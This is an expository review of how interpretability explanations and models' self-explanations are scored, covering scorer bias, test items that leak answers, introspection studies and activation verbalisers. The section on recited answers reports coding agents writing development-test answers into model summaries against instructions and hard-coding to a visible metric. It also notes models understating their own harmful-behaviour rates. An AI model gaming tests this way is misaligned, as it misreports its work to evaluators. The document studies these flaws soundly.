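The method began with neurons, the model's own individual units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used only the company's own models. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, then simulated each neuron by predicting its activity on every token from only the description and the text.

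SAEBench includes a version of this pipeline in a standard benchmark and compares more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each feature, then uses it to predict which passages activate the feature. The test passages cover a range of activation strengths and include random ones as controls. Because GPT-4o-mini does both tasks for every autoencoder, any general advantage it gets from reading its own phrasing largely cancels out in comparisons between autoencoders. That advantage still affects the absolute scores and any comparison with studies that used other models.

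### What moves the scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examine comparisons between studies. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time, using features from Apertus and from Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. They tried four collections of text, five random draws of example passages, two explainers, and four wordings of each description (the original and three paraphrases). For comparison, they also tried three types of autoencoder. Gemini Flash, a Google model, was the scorer throughout.

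The table gives the percentage of variance each choice accounts for, with Pythia first and Apertus second. These percentages exclude differences between features.

| Score | Text collection | Draw of passages | Explainer | Wording | Type of autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
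| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The type of autoencoder, which most such studies are meant to compare, accounts for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus. Fuzzing has the most worrying results, because rewording a description without changing its meaning should not change its score. A large effect from the text collection is easier to justify, since a feature that responds to computer code may have little to respond to on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where that justification is weak.

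The percentages are approximate because the study didn't test every combination of choices. The explainer's share is based on only two models, both small and similarly capable. Comparing a weak explainer with a strong one would probably have produced a larger share.

Random draws can change a score even when the description barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring. Their printed simulation prompt has the model give one number per passage rather than one per token, so each correlation may be computed from only a few numbers, which would add to the noise.

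Much of the effect of the draws seems to be common to all features. On Apertus, the average simulation score over 159 features was 0.46 on the third draw and −0.13 on the fifth. If the draws had affected each feature independently, the effects would have mostly averaged out, leaving differences of a few hundredths. The averages for Pythia rose and fell in almost exactly the same pattern. One possible cause is that the random number generator picked passages at the same positions in every feature's list. A shift that affects every feature alike cancels when two methods are compared on the same draw, just as a judge's severity cancels when the same judge scores both, but it doesn't cancel when two papers use different draws.

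A common shift would also leave the order of the features unchanged, but the order was unstable too. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than chance would predict. Anyone who picks out the best-explained features for closer study should therefore repeat the scoring with new draws first. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend such a check before any comparison. They suggest calculating the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

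intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

They treat a value below 0.5 as a sign that the scores are unreliable. Comparing the descriptions cannot replace this check, because descriptions from different draws were very similar even when their scores differed widely.

### Two explainers and one scorer

The two explainers were Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Gemini Flash scored both sets of descriptions, including its own. The study describes using one scorer as a way to isolate the explainer's effect. This keeps the scorer's general severity from biasing the comparison, but it can't remove any preference Gemini Flash may have for its own descriptions. The table shows the average scores for Apertus.

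| Score from Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash's descriptions | GPT-4o-mini's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.672 | 0.709 |
| Detection | 0.617 | 0.623 |
| Fuzzing | 0.520 | 0.525 |
| Purity | 0.564 | 0.589 |

GPT-4o-mini's descriptions scored higher on all four measures. On Pythia, the averages for the two explainers differed by 0.013 at most. There is no sign here of a scorer that pushes its own descriptions into first place, but a smaller preference could still be present. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's descriptions are better by q, and each scorer adds p to descriptions from its own family. The lead that each scorer gives to GPT-4o-mini is then

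lead with Gemini as scorer = q − p

lead with GPT-4o-mini as scorer = q + p

The published simulation scores give only the first equation, q − p = 0.037. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions might be better by 0.037, with no bias in Gemini's scoring, or they might be better by 0.087, with Gemini adding 0.05 to the score of its own descriptions. If GPT-4o-mini had also scored both sets and given its own descriptions a lead of 0.097, then q would be 0.067 and p would be 0.030. If both scorers had given GPT-4o-mini's descriptions a lead of 0.037, p would be zero.

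This calculation assumes that both scorers favour their own family equally. That assumption can't be tested with only two scorers, so a third from an unrelated family would be useful. It would also show whether the 5% of variance in simulation scores attributed to the explainer is an underestimate, which could happen if Gemini's bias toward its own descriptions hid part of GPT-4o-mini's advantage.

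Adding a second scorer to the Pythia experiment would have taken about two hours. Each of the roughly 249 features took ten calls to a language model, two to write descriptions and eight to score them. A second scorer would have added eight calls per feature, or about 2,000 in all. The study's experiments on Pythia used 23,665 calls, at a rate of about 1,000 an hour.

Adding a second scorer would not show why one set of descriptions scored higher. GPT-4o-mini tends to write longer descriptions, and limiting both explainers to ten words lowered the simulation and detection scores on Apertus. Some of GPT-4o-mini's lead could therefore come from length, so a panel should also score the ten-word versions.

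The explainer also affects which features seem well explained. The published overlap figures imply that the two explainers' lists of top ten Pythia features shared four features when scored by simulation and only one when scored by detection. Ties may account for part of the low overlap for detection. With yes/no answers on ten active and ten inactive passages, the detection score moves in steps of 0.05, so many features tie and the choice of a top ten is partly arbitrary.

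The paraphrases have a similar problem. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored them, and Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases may have made the scores look more stable than they are. They ran a small check in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases and Gemini still scored them. The table compares the intraclass correlations, where a higher value means that rewording affected the scores less.

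| Score | Gemini's paraphrases | GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.860 | 0.797 |
| Detection | 0.824 | 0.868 |
| Fuzzing | 0.240 | 0.328 |
| Purity | 0.650 | 0.459 |

Stability fell for simulation and purity but rose for the other two, and the confidence intervals overlap in every row. Purity is the clearest candidate for a family effect, since its reliability would drop from moderate to poor. The main result for simulation and detection holds with either writer. The researchers did not concede the same about the explainers, although the overlap there is of the same kind.

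### Items that give the answer away

A panel of scorers from several families can still produce misleading scores if the test items reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined items from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions with their scores. For a feature of the small OpenAI model GPT-2, a typical fuzzing test has 20 passages in which the feature is active and five in which it isn't. Each passage has some marked tokens, and the scorer has to say whether they fit the description.

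The pipeline cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point is usually the ninth token, and it is usually marked. In the inactive passages, the pipeline places the marks without regard to the text, and the ninth token is almost never marked. A test-taker could therefore ignore both the description and the words, and answer yes whenever the ninth token is marked.

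Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 features. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on active and inactive passages) was 0.979. The language models that had used the descriptions on the same tests averaged 0.838. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama-3.1-70B 0.812, so the rule beat scorers from both families.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code, and the exact version is uncertain. If the marks on the inactive passages were placed randomly, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead. A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. It scored 0.969.

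A short formula limits how well any rule of this kind can do:

highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + d)

Here d measures how far the marks on active passages differ from those on inactive ones. It is 0 if the two sets of marks follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap. A score of 0.969 requires a d of at least 0.938, so the marks alone nearly separate the two groups. If the pipeline copied the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active one, d would be 0 and no rule based on marks could do better than chance on average. Chen derives this remedy but has not built a test with it.

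Other pipelines have different cues:

- Delphi, an open-source tool from the research group EleutherAI, always marks the same position in its inactive passages. A rule based on that position scored 0.978. The tool also reuses passages, so 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature had already appeared among the explainer's examples.
- OpenAI's files for the GPT-2 XL neurons list the five most active passages first. Predicting activity on those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used it.
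- SAEBench shows its passages without marks, which leaves these rules nothing to work with, although it too centres most active passages on the peak.

Changing the scorer's family can't fix items like these, because every scorer receives the same passages with the same marks. A worthless description could score about 0.97 if a Gemini scorer identifies inactive passages by their extra marks. If Claude and Llama scorers do the same, all three will agree, and the description will seem to have passed a cross-family test.

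It is less clear whether the language models used the cues. Few items can settle this, because following the ninth token almost always gives the right answer. Three scorers each judged 11 active passages in which the ninth token was unmarked, and they correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. This is weak evidence against their using the ninth-token rule. The scorers also tended to do better on features where counting marks worked better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of marks, or sharply defined features may just be easier to score by either method.

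Chen also looked for an effect on the ranking of features but did not find one. A scorer's results on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its results on passages without the central peak. The test covered only 49 features and one scorer, so it can't rule out some reordering. On present evidence, the cues are a stronger reason to distrust the level of the scores than their ranking of features.

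A scorer trained on such items can learn a lot without descriptions. Chen trained a small model on passages from 360 features to predict which tokens would be active, then tested it on 100 other features. With descriptions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activity. The same kind of model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% as much. Some of that correlation may reflect which words tend to activate features in general, as well as where the peak falls.

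Chen built new passages to test whether a scorer uses the description. Each was 64 tokens long, with the point of strongest activity at a random position. The best rule that predicted the same position for every feature now scored only 0.015. Chen then ran each scorer once with the correct descriptions and once with shuffled ones, the same control used in prediction tests.

| Scorer | Right description | Shuffled description |
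|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both scorers used the descriptions, since their scores fell almost to zero without the right text, even though the passages were the same. The gap between 0.331 and 0.194 shows how much the absolute score depends on the scorer. On Neuronpedia's original passages, Llama scored 0.386, twice its 0.194 here. But simply predicting activity on the central token scored 0.720 on those passages, so Llama's higher score is weaker evidence that the descriptions are informative.

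Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Chen, who works at Dimension Gate, reports no affiliation with TypeSafe AI and no funding from it. The main comparison also doesn't depend on Jev alone, because the Llama model, which anyone can download, shows the same pattern. A larger problem for a cross-family panel is that TypeSafe AI has not disclosed Jev's design or training data, so nobody outside the company can tell which family Jev belongs to or whether it was trained on the output of another developer's model.

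### Developers grading descriptions of their own models

A developer has good reasons to use its own models to describe and grade features of its own models. It already has access to them, and it can keep unreleased models inside the company. But this practice combines several of the overlaps that matter most, and outsiders can check the results only if the developer publishes the descriptions, the test passages and the recorded activity. OpenAI published all of these for its GPT-2 neurons, along with GPT-4's simulations.

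Chen used that release to test two scorers from outside OpenAI on 400 of the neurons. Both scorers received GPT-4's descriptions and the same passages. The table gives the average correlation between the neurons' predicted and real activity.

| Scorer | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.160 |
| Jev | 0.197 |
| Jev, shuffled descriptions | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 |

GPT-4's descriptions carry information that models from other developers can use. If they had been useful only to GPT-4, both outside scorers would have scored near zero. Instead, Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Llama scored lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a model of its size would probably do worse than GPT-4 with anyone's descriptions.

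Jev's lead is less impressive than it looks. Most of it (0.027 of the 0.037) comes from judging which passages are more active overall, rather than which tokens within them are active. When Chen compared the order of the predictions instead of their size, GPT-4 scored slightly higher, at 0.083 against 0.074, but the difference was not significant. Jev may also have seen the OpenAI files in training, as they have been public since 2023.

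These results can't show whether GPT-4 gained anything from reading its own descriptions. GPT-4 might have scored 0.160 with equally good descriptions from any source, or it might have scored 0.130 with those and gained 0.030 from familiar phrasing. Changing only the scorer mixes this effect with differences in the scorers' ability. A test would need a second explainer, such as a Claude or Qwen model, to describe the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 and the outside scorers would all work from both sets of descriptions. If GPT-4's descriptions, compared with the second set, helped GPT-4 more than they helped the other scorers, the difference would estimate GPT-4's advantage.

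In OpenAI's files, a predictor given only the average activity of each passage, and nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288, more than any of the language models. Before comparing explainers, a researcher could remove the effect of differences in overall activity between passages by subtracting each passage's average from both the predicted and the real activity, then calculating the correlation from what remains. By that measure, Jev scores 0.165 and GPT-4 scores 0.143.

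## Applying the checks to models' explanations of themselves

Researchers let a language model be both the explainer and the model being explained because it may have information about its own decisions that outsiders can't observe, an advantage called *privileged access*. But a self-explanation can score well without privileged access. Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, and another model from the same family could have written an equally good one, since models with similar training may decide for similar reasons. A test for privileged access therefore has to separate its effect from the effects of general plausibility and similar training.

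### How much self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employee turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas such as the one about the car. Except in the dilemmas, both questions in a pair describe combinations of features that occur in real data, because artificial edits can create impossible patients. Five predictor models forecast each tested model's answer to the second question, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer: Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b.

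The main measure is the *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Gemma 3 4B, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19%, so the normalised gain was 10.82/29.63 = 36.5%. This was the highest of the 18 scores, and the lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B.

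Normalising can change the order of two models. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations added 8.06 points and Gemini 3 Flash's added 7.81. But Flash was easier to predict without explanations, so its normalised gain is higher, at 30.8% compared with 28.4%.

A score of 100% isn't possible, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the questions repeatedly and calculated the score of a predictor that always predicts the model's most common answer. It would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whose actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%.

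Some failures also don't show up in the averages. Across all models, the normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors much less accurate (−30.4%).

Part of the gain may come from explanations making the first answer sound firm, even if they reveal little about the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, compared with 20.4% when it saw the explanations.

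### Agreement among the predictors

The five predictors' rankings of the 18 models had a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.69 between pairs of predictors. Mayne and colleagues also averaged every group of four predictors, and the five resulting rankings had a W of 0.950.

The second figure is higher because any two groups share three of their four members. If the five predictors' scores were unrelated but equally variable, the averages of two groups would still have a correlation of 3/4, and W would be about (1 + 4 × 0.75)/5 = 0.80. The first figure, 0.75, is therefore the better guide to how far the predictors agree. It still doesn't settle the order near the top, where nine models have normalised gains between 32.8% and 36.5%.

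Predictors from different families often failed together. With GPT-5.2's explanations, they were wrong 18% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in about 0.02% of cases, but all five were wrong in 7.7%. Across the ten models with published figures, this rate ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases "highly misleading", but their definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation. All five could also be wrong because the explained model answered inconsistently.

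The researchers looked for family preference by inspecting a chart of each predictor's results. Gemma-3-27B seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models, the two OpenAI predictors showed no bias toward the GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the Gemini 3 models relatively low scores. The panel had no Claude predictor, so the results can't show whether one would have favoured Claude's explanations.

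Mayne and colleagues consider any bias marginal and unimportant for their claim that self-explanations help. That is reasonable, because the gain was positive for every pairing of predictor and explained model except GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3 0.6B. Any bias matters more for the ranking, which puts a Gemma model first. Subtracting each predictor's average and each explained model's average from the scores would be a more reliable way than inspection to check whether same-family pairings score unusually high.

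Normalising doesn't fully remove the effect of a predictor's strength either. The earlier formula for the gain, f × (r − a), becomes f × (r − a)/(1 − a), which still falls as the predictor's own accuracy a rises, unless the explanation is always right. The published accuracies fit this pattern. The three weaker predictors were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations and had normalised gains of 33% to 36%. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% and 79% of the time without explanations and had normalised gains of about 24% and 23%. The comparison is rough because, judging by the number of forecasts, the figures for these two stronger predictors appear to cover only the GPT-5 models.

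### Exchanging explanations between models

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If the answers hadn't matched, the replacement would often have argued for an answer the explained model didn't give. They also used only predictors from outside both families, so that no predictor could benefit from familiar phrasing or from similarity to the explained model.

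In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. A second question described an employee with more education and more time at the company, and the models gave different answers. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

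The table shows the average normalised gains for up to three top models in each family. The first column of figures is calculated from the main results, which include predictors from the explained model's own family.

| Family | Own explanations, all five predictors | Own explanations, outside predictors | Borrowed explanations, outside predictors | Published lead of own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
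| Qwen 3 | 32.9% | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.1% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 29.7% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 29.6% | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Self-explanations outperformed borrowed ones in every family, and all five confidence intervals exclude zero. The lead amounts to roughly 5 to 12 more correct forecasts per 1,000. Borrowed explanations still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, the same proportion that Hong and Roth found with borrowed reasoning.

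The first two columns of figures give a rough check on family preference. No family's score fell by more than 0.1 points after removing related predictors, so those predictors don't seem to have inflated the results for these models. Gemini's score rose most, but removing a strong predictor such as Gemini 3 Flash, which gains little from explanations, would raise almost any family's score.

Anyone repeating the test should use the same predictors for a model's own explanations and for borrowed ones. The main text excludes predictors from both the explainer's family and the family of the model being explained, but the formula in the appendix excludes only those from the explainer's family. Under that formula, the relatively weak Qwen predictor would be used on borrowed explanations of a Qwen model but not on the model's own. Judging by the predictors' overall accuracy, this could give the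 self-explanations a lead of about 1 percentage point, which is more than Qwen's entire lead. The same calculation barely changes the leads for Claude and GPT-5 and would make Gemini's larger.

The results may also depend on what counts as a family. Mayne and colleagues treat Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 as separate families, although Google developed both. If Gemini's explanations suit Gemma models unusually well, Gemma's true lead is larger than the measured 1.7 points.

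### What the lead could mean

Most of the models reason at length before they answer, and a model that can consult its own reasoning has an advantage over an outsider, but this doesn't account for the whole lead. The Gemma models produce no such reasoning and still explained themselves better than outsiders did. In a separate test that exchanged explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, self-explanations led by 3.4 and 8.9 points with reasoning switched off. For the Qwen models, reading the reasoning traces helped predictors less than reading the explanations did, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long.

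The order of the answer and explanation could also matter, and Mayne and colleagues randomized it. A model that explains first can base its answer on that explanation, which requires no knowledge of a hidden decision. Reporting the lead separately for each order would show how much this contributes.

A more basic problem is that each outside model explained its own answer, without being shown how the explained model had answered other questions. The lead is good evidence that models have partly different reasons and convey some of them. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the explanations contain information an observer couldn't derive from the model's behaviour, because the outside models weren't shown that behaviour.

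The test also can't distinguish self-knowledge from similarity within a model family, because it never uses explanations from another model in the same family. GPT-5 mini might explain GPT-5.2's decisions as well as GPT-5.2 does. Adding such explanations as a third condition would separate the two effects. Suppose the normalised gain is 36% with a model's own explanations, 35% with those of another model in its family, and 32% with those of models from other families. Only 1 point of the 4-point lead would then be specific to the model, and 3 would come from the family. The other model from the family should be about as capable as the explained model, and the predictors should come from other families.

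A small lead doesn't prove that a model has little information about itself. If two models would answer the second question the same way, an explanation from either may lead to the right forecast. The lead was 4.6 points on breast cancer but only 0.9 on the moral dilemmas, and such differences could reflect how often the models disagree as well as how much information they have about themselves.

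It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond short descriptions with a yes/no answer. In a smaller test with written scenarios about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma-3-27B.

### Evidence for introspection

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the outside model a better chance of predicting another model's behaviour by training it on examples of that behaviour. They asked models about hypothetical situations, for example what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to continue a list of animals. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then reversed the roles. The table shows each model's accuracy on new tasks.

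| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Llama as predictor | GPT-4o as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap: GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

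In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the training included no questions about the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict the second letter of its answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off the letter. A model could do this correctly and still give a false reason for its answer. The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on a task closer to explanation, predicting whether an influence such as the follow-up question "Are you sure?" would change the answer. Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time.

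Similarity between models is a problem here as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two learned from different data or learn in different ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting models more similar to themselves, but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

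A researcher can control for this by using several outsiders and measuring how often each one behaves like the explained model. Suppose outsiders that match it on 60%, 70% and 80% of questions predict it with accuracies of 40%, 45% and 50%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a perfect match gives 60%. If the model predicts itself with 60% accuracy, resemblance is enough to explain the result, while 70% would suggest that something beyond resemblance is involved. Because the straight line is an assumption, the outsiders that most resemble the model are the most informative.

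Results on privileged access are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. But the Qwen and Llama models that Karvonen and colleagues trained showed no such advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

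Simple controls can reveal when apparent self-knowledge is not real. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their real behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35.

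Averaging removes some noise, which gives that last figure an unfair advantage. But each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The answers mainly reflected a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They were also biased in the models' favour, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

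This doesn't contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because a model might explain one decision well but estimate its habits poorly. It does show why a self-report should be compared with the same report about a generic model. Blandfort and Pawar also found that, on a test of academic subjects, only about 4% of the measurable variation in behaviour was specific to a model, so even perfect self-knowledge could add very little there.

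### Descriptions translated from activations

Another approach uses a second language model, the *verbaliser*, instead of the model's own account of itself. The verbaliser receives the explained model's activations, the lists of numbers that model computes while reading a text, and describes them in words. It is usually a copy of the explained model, so the two share nearly all their knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the descriptions come from the activations or from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

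The first tests used standard questions, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the explained model and the verbaliser, a trained verbalising method called LIT averaged 64%, and an untrained one called Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it received only the original text and the question, without any activations. These tests therefore can't show that a verbaliser has learned anything about the explained model.

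The researchers then invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies so that they could control which model was trained on facts about these people. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Explained model knows the facts | Verbaliser knows the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

The methods failed completely when only the explained model knew the facts. When only the verbaliser knew them, a faithful description of the explained model would have contained none of them, yet accuracy was as high as when both models knew them. Lucky guesses account for some of the accuracy in the last two rows, because each kind of fact there had at most ten possible values. Patchscopes also produces many answers per question, and only one has to be correct. But guessing can't explain why the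 explained model's knowledge made no difference.

Switching to a verbaliser from another family is not yet a good remedy. When Ministral, a Mistral model, read Llama's activations using LIT, it scored between 0% and 20% on the standard questions, compared with 41% to 84% for the Llama verbaliser. A test of these methods therefore needs a run with the text alone and a set of facts that only one of the two models has learned. Li and colleagues used only models with about 8 billion parameters, so larger verbalisers may behave differently.

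An accurate description of a model's activations may still not explain its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions that a newer verbalising method, the natural-language autoencoder, produced for prompt edits that had changed a model's behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Predictors had to infer the connection themselves, which may help explain why the descriptions did not improve their forecasts.

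## Applying the checks to tools built for language-model readers

An AI agent that analyses data fits a statistical model, reads the summary the software prints, and draws its conclusions from that text. The summary is an explanation intended for a language model. If developers improve the summary by testing it on one language model, it may suit only that model.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed summaries of this kind in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* and tested them on readers from more than one model family. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar term "agentic interpretability" for something else, a conversation in which a language model helps a person understand that model.

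### Evolving models that print well

In the project, a coding agent edits a file of Python code that defines a regression model, which predicts a number from a row of inputs. The code must fit the model to data, make predictions and print a summary of the fitted model. After each edit, the agent receives two scores. One is the model's average rank for prediction error on 65 datasets. The other, the agent interpretability score, is the share of questions about fitted models that GPT-4o answers correctly from the printed summaries alone. The agent keeps trying new ideas until someone stops it. Nine runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced 467 models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones.

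One of the tests works as follows:

1. A program generates data from the formula y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ + noise, with a third input, x₂, that has no effect.
2. It fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), which prints y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
3. GPT-4o receives the printed summary and a question: what does the model predict for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0?
4. The correct answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and GPT-4o passes if its answer is close enough.

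GPT-4o is a predictor here, so the score depends partly on its arithmetic and its tendency to guess. Given this summary, GPT-4o passed three of four example questions but failed the one about which input would produce a given output.

### Recited answers

The researchers wrote 200 tests, used 43 of them in the development loop and held out the other 157. Their prompt told the coding agents not to simply write out the answers, but some agents built models whose summaries contained answers to the development tests. These models scored much lower on the held-out tests. This happened most with Codex at its highest reasoning setting. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) also found coding agents hard-coding against a visible metric, in work on Quran recitation data. Using a reader from a different model family would not have exposed the answers written into the summaries, because any language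 model can copy an answer that the summary states.

The held-out tests are a good safeguard, but their mix of questions differs from the development set's. The held-out set has 26 tests in each of five categories and 27 in the sixth, whereas 17 of the 43 development tests require a prediction at a given input and only two require working backwards from an output. A model's score can therefore change between the two sets even if it recited nothing. The paper describes the split as random, but a random split would almost never produce such even categories in the held-out set.

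Singh and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores, but only after leaving out the models whose scores fell most. Leaving them out raises the correlation, so the 0.65 figure is weak evidence of how well a development score predicts the held-out score of a model that nobody has inspected.

### Accuracy that the summary leaves out

Eight of the ten highlighted models have a display designed separately from the predictor. One of them, HingeEBM, fits a sum of bent lines, then adds a correction from a more complicated model if enough variation remains unexplained. Its display replaces the bent lines with a single straight-line equation and leaves out the correction.

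The paper's own example shows the effect. In the data, y rises by 1.5 for each unit of x₂ above zero, but by only 0.3 for each unit below zero. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

At x₂ = −2, with the other inputs at zero, this equation gives −3.2. The formula behind the data gives −0.6, and the fitted model should be close to that because its hidden part captures the bend. The summary also wrongly calls the model "Ridge Regression". Another highlighted model, built from hundreds of small steps, prints the same wrong label.

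The tests penalise such a gap only where the printed equation and the full model disagree. Many of them use data from simple linear formulas, where the hidden correction changes little. On real data, HingeEBM had a prediction rank of 0.19, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, while ordinary linear regression scored 0.60 or worse. A straight-line equation is unlikely to predict much better than linear regression, so most of HingeEBM's advantage presumably comes from the parts it doesn't print. HingeEBM then gets credit for the full model's accuracy and the printed equation's readability, even though the two are different functions.

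The model with the highest held-out score of the ten (0.80) uses one predictor for batches of cases but displays the formula from another predictor. If it also uses that formula for single queries, the tests only compare the formula with itself.

A researcher can measure the gap without a language model, by using a program to calculate the printed equation's predictions on each real dataset and compare them with the model's own. If the predictions differ widely, even an agent that reads the summary correctly will describe a different model from the one it is using.

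### Changing the reader

Singh and colleagues rescored 41 models from one run with two other readers to check whether the scores depended on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-5.4's and at 0.85 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-5.4 was stricter than GPT-4o on most models, and Haiku was more lenient. The researchers conclude that the results are consistent across readers.

The paper is inconsistent about which tests these scores come from: the 43 development tests according to the text, but the held-out tests according to the figure caption. If the text is right, recited answers could have raised the agreement. The caption seems more likely to be correct, because the paper reports scores of 50% and 0.15 with GPT-5.4, and a single run of 43 tests can't produce either. The nearest possible scores are 49% and 51% to the 50%, and 0.14 and 0.16 to the 0.15. A single run of the 157 held-out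 tests could produce both reported scores. Averages over repeated runs of the 43 tests could too, so the question isn't fully settled.

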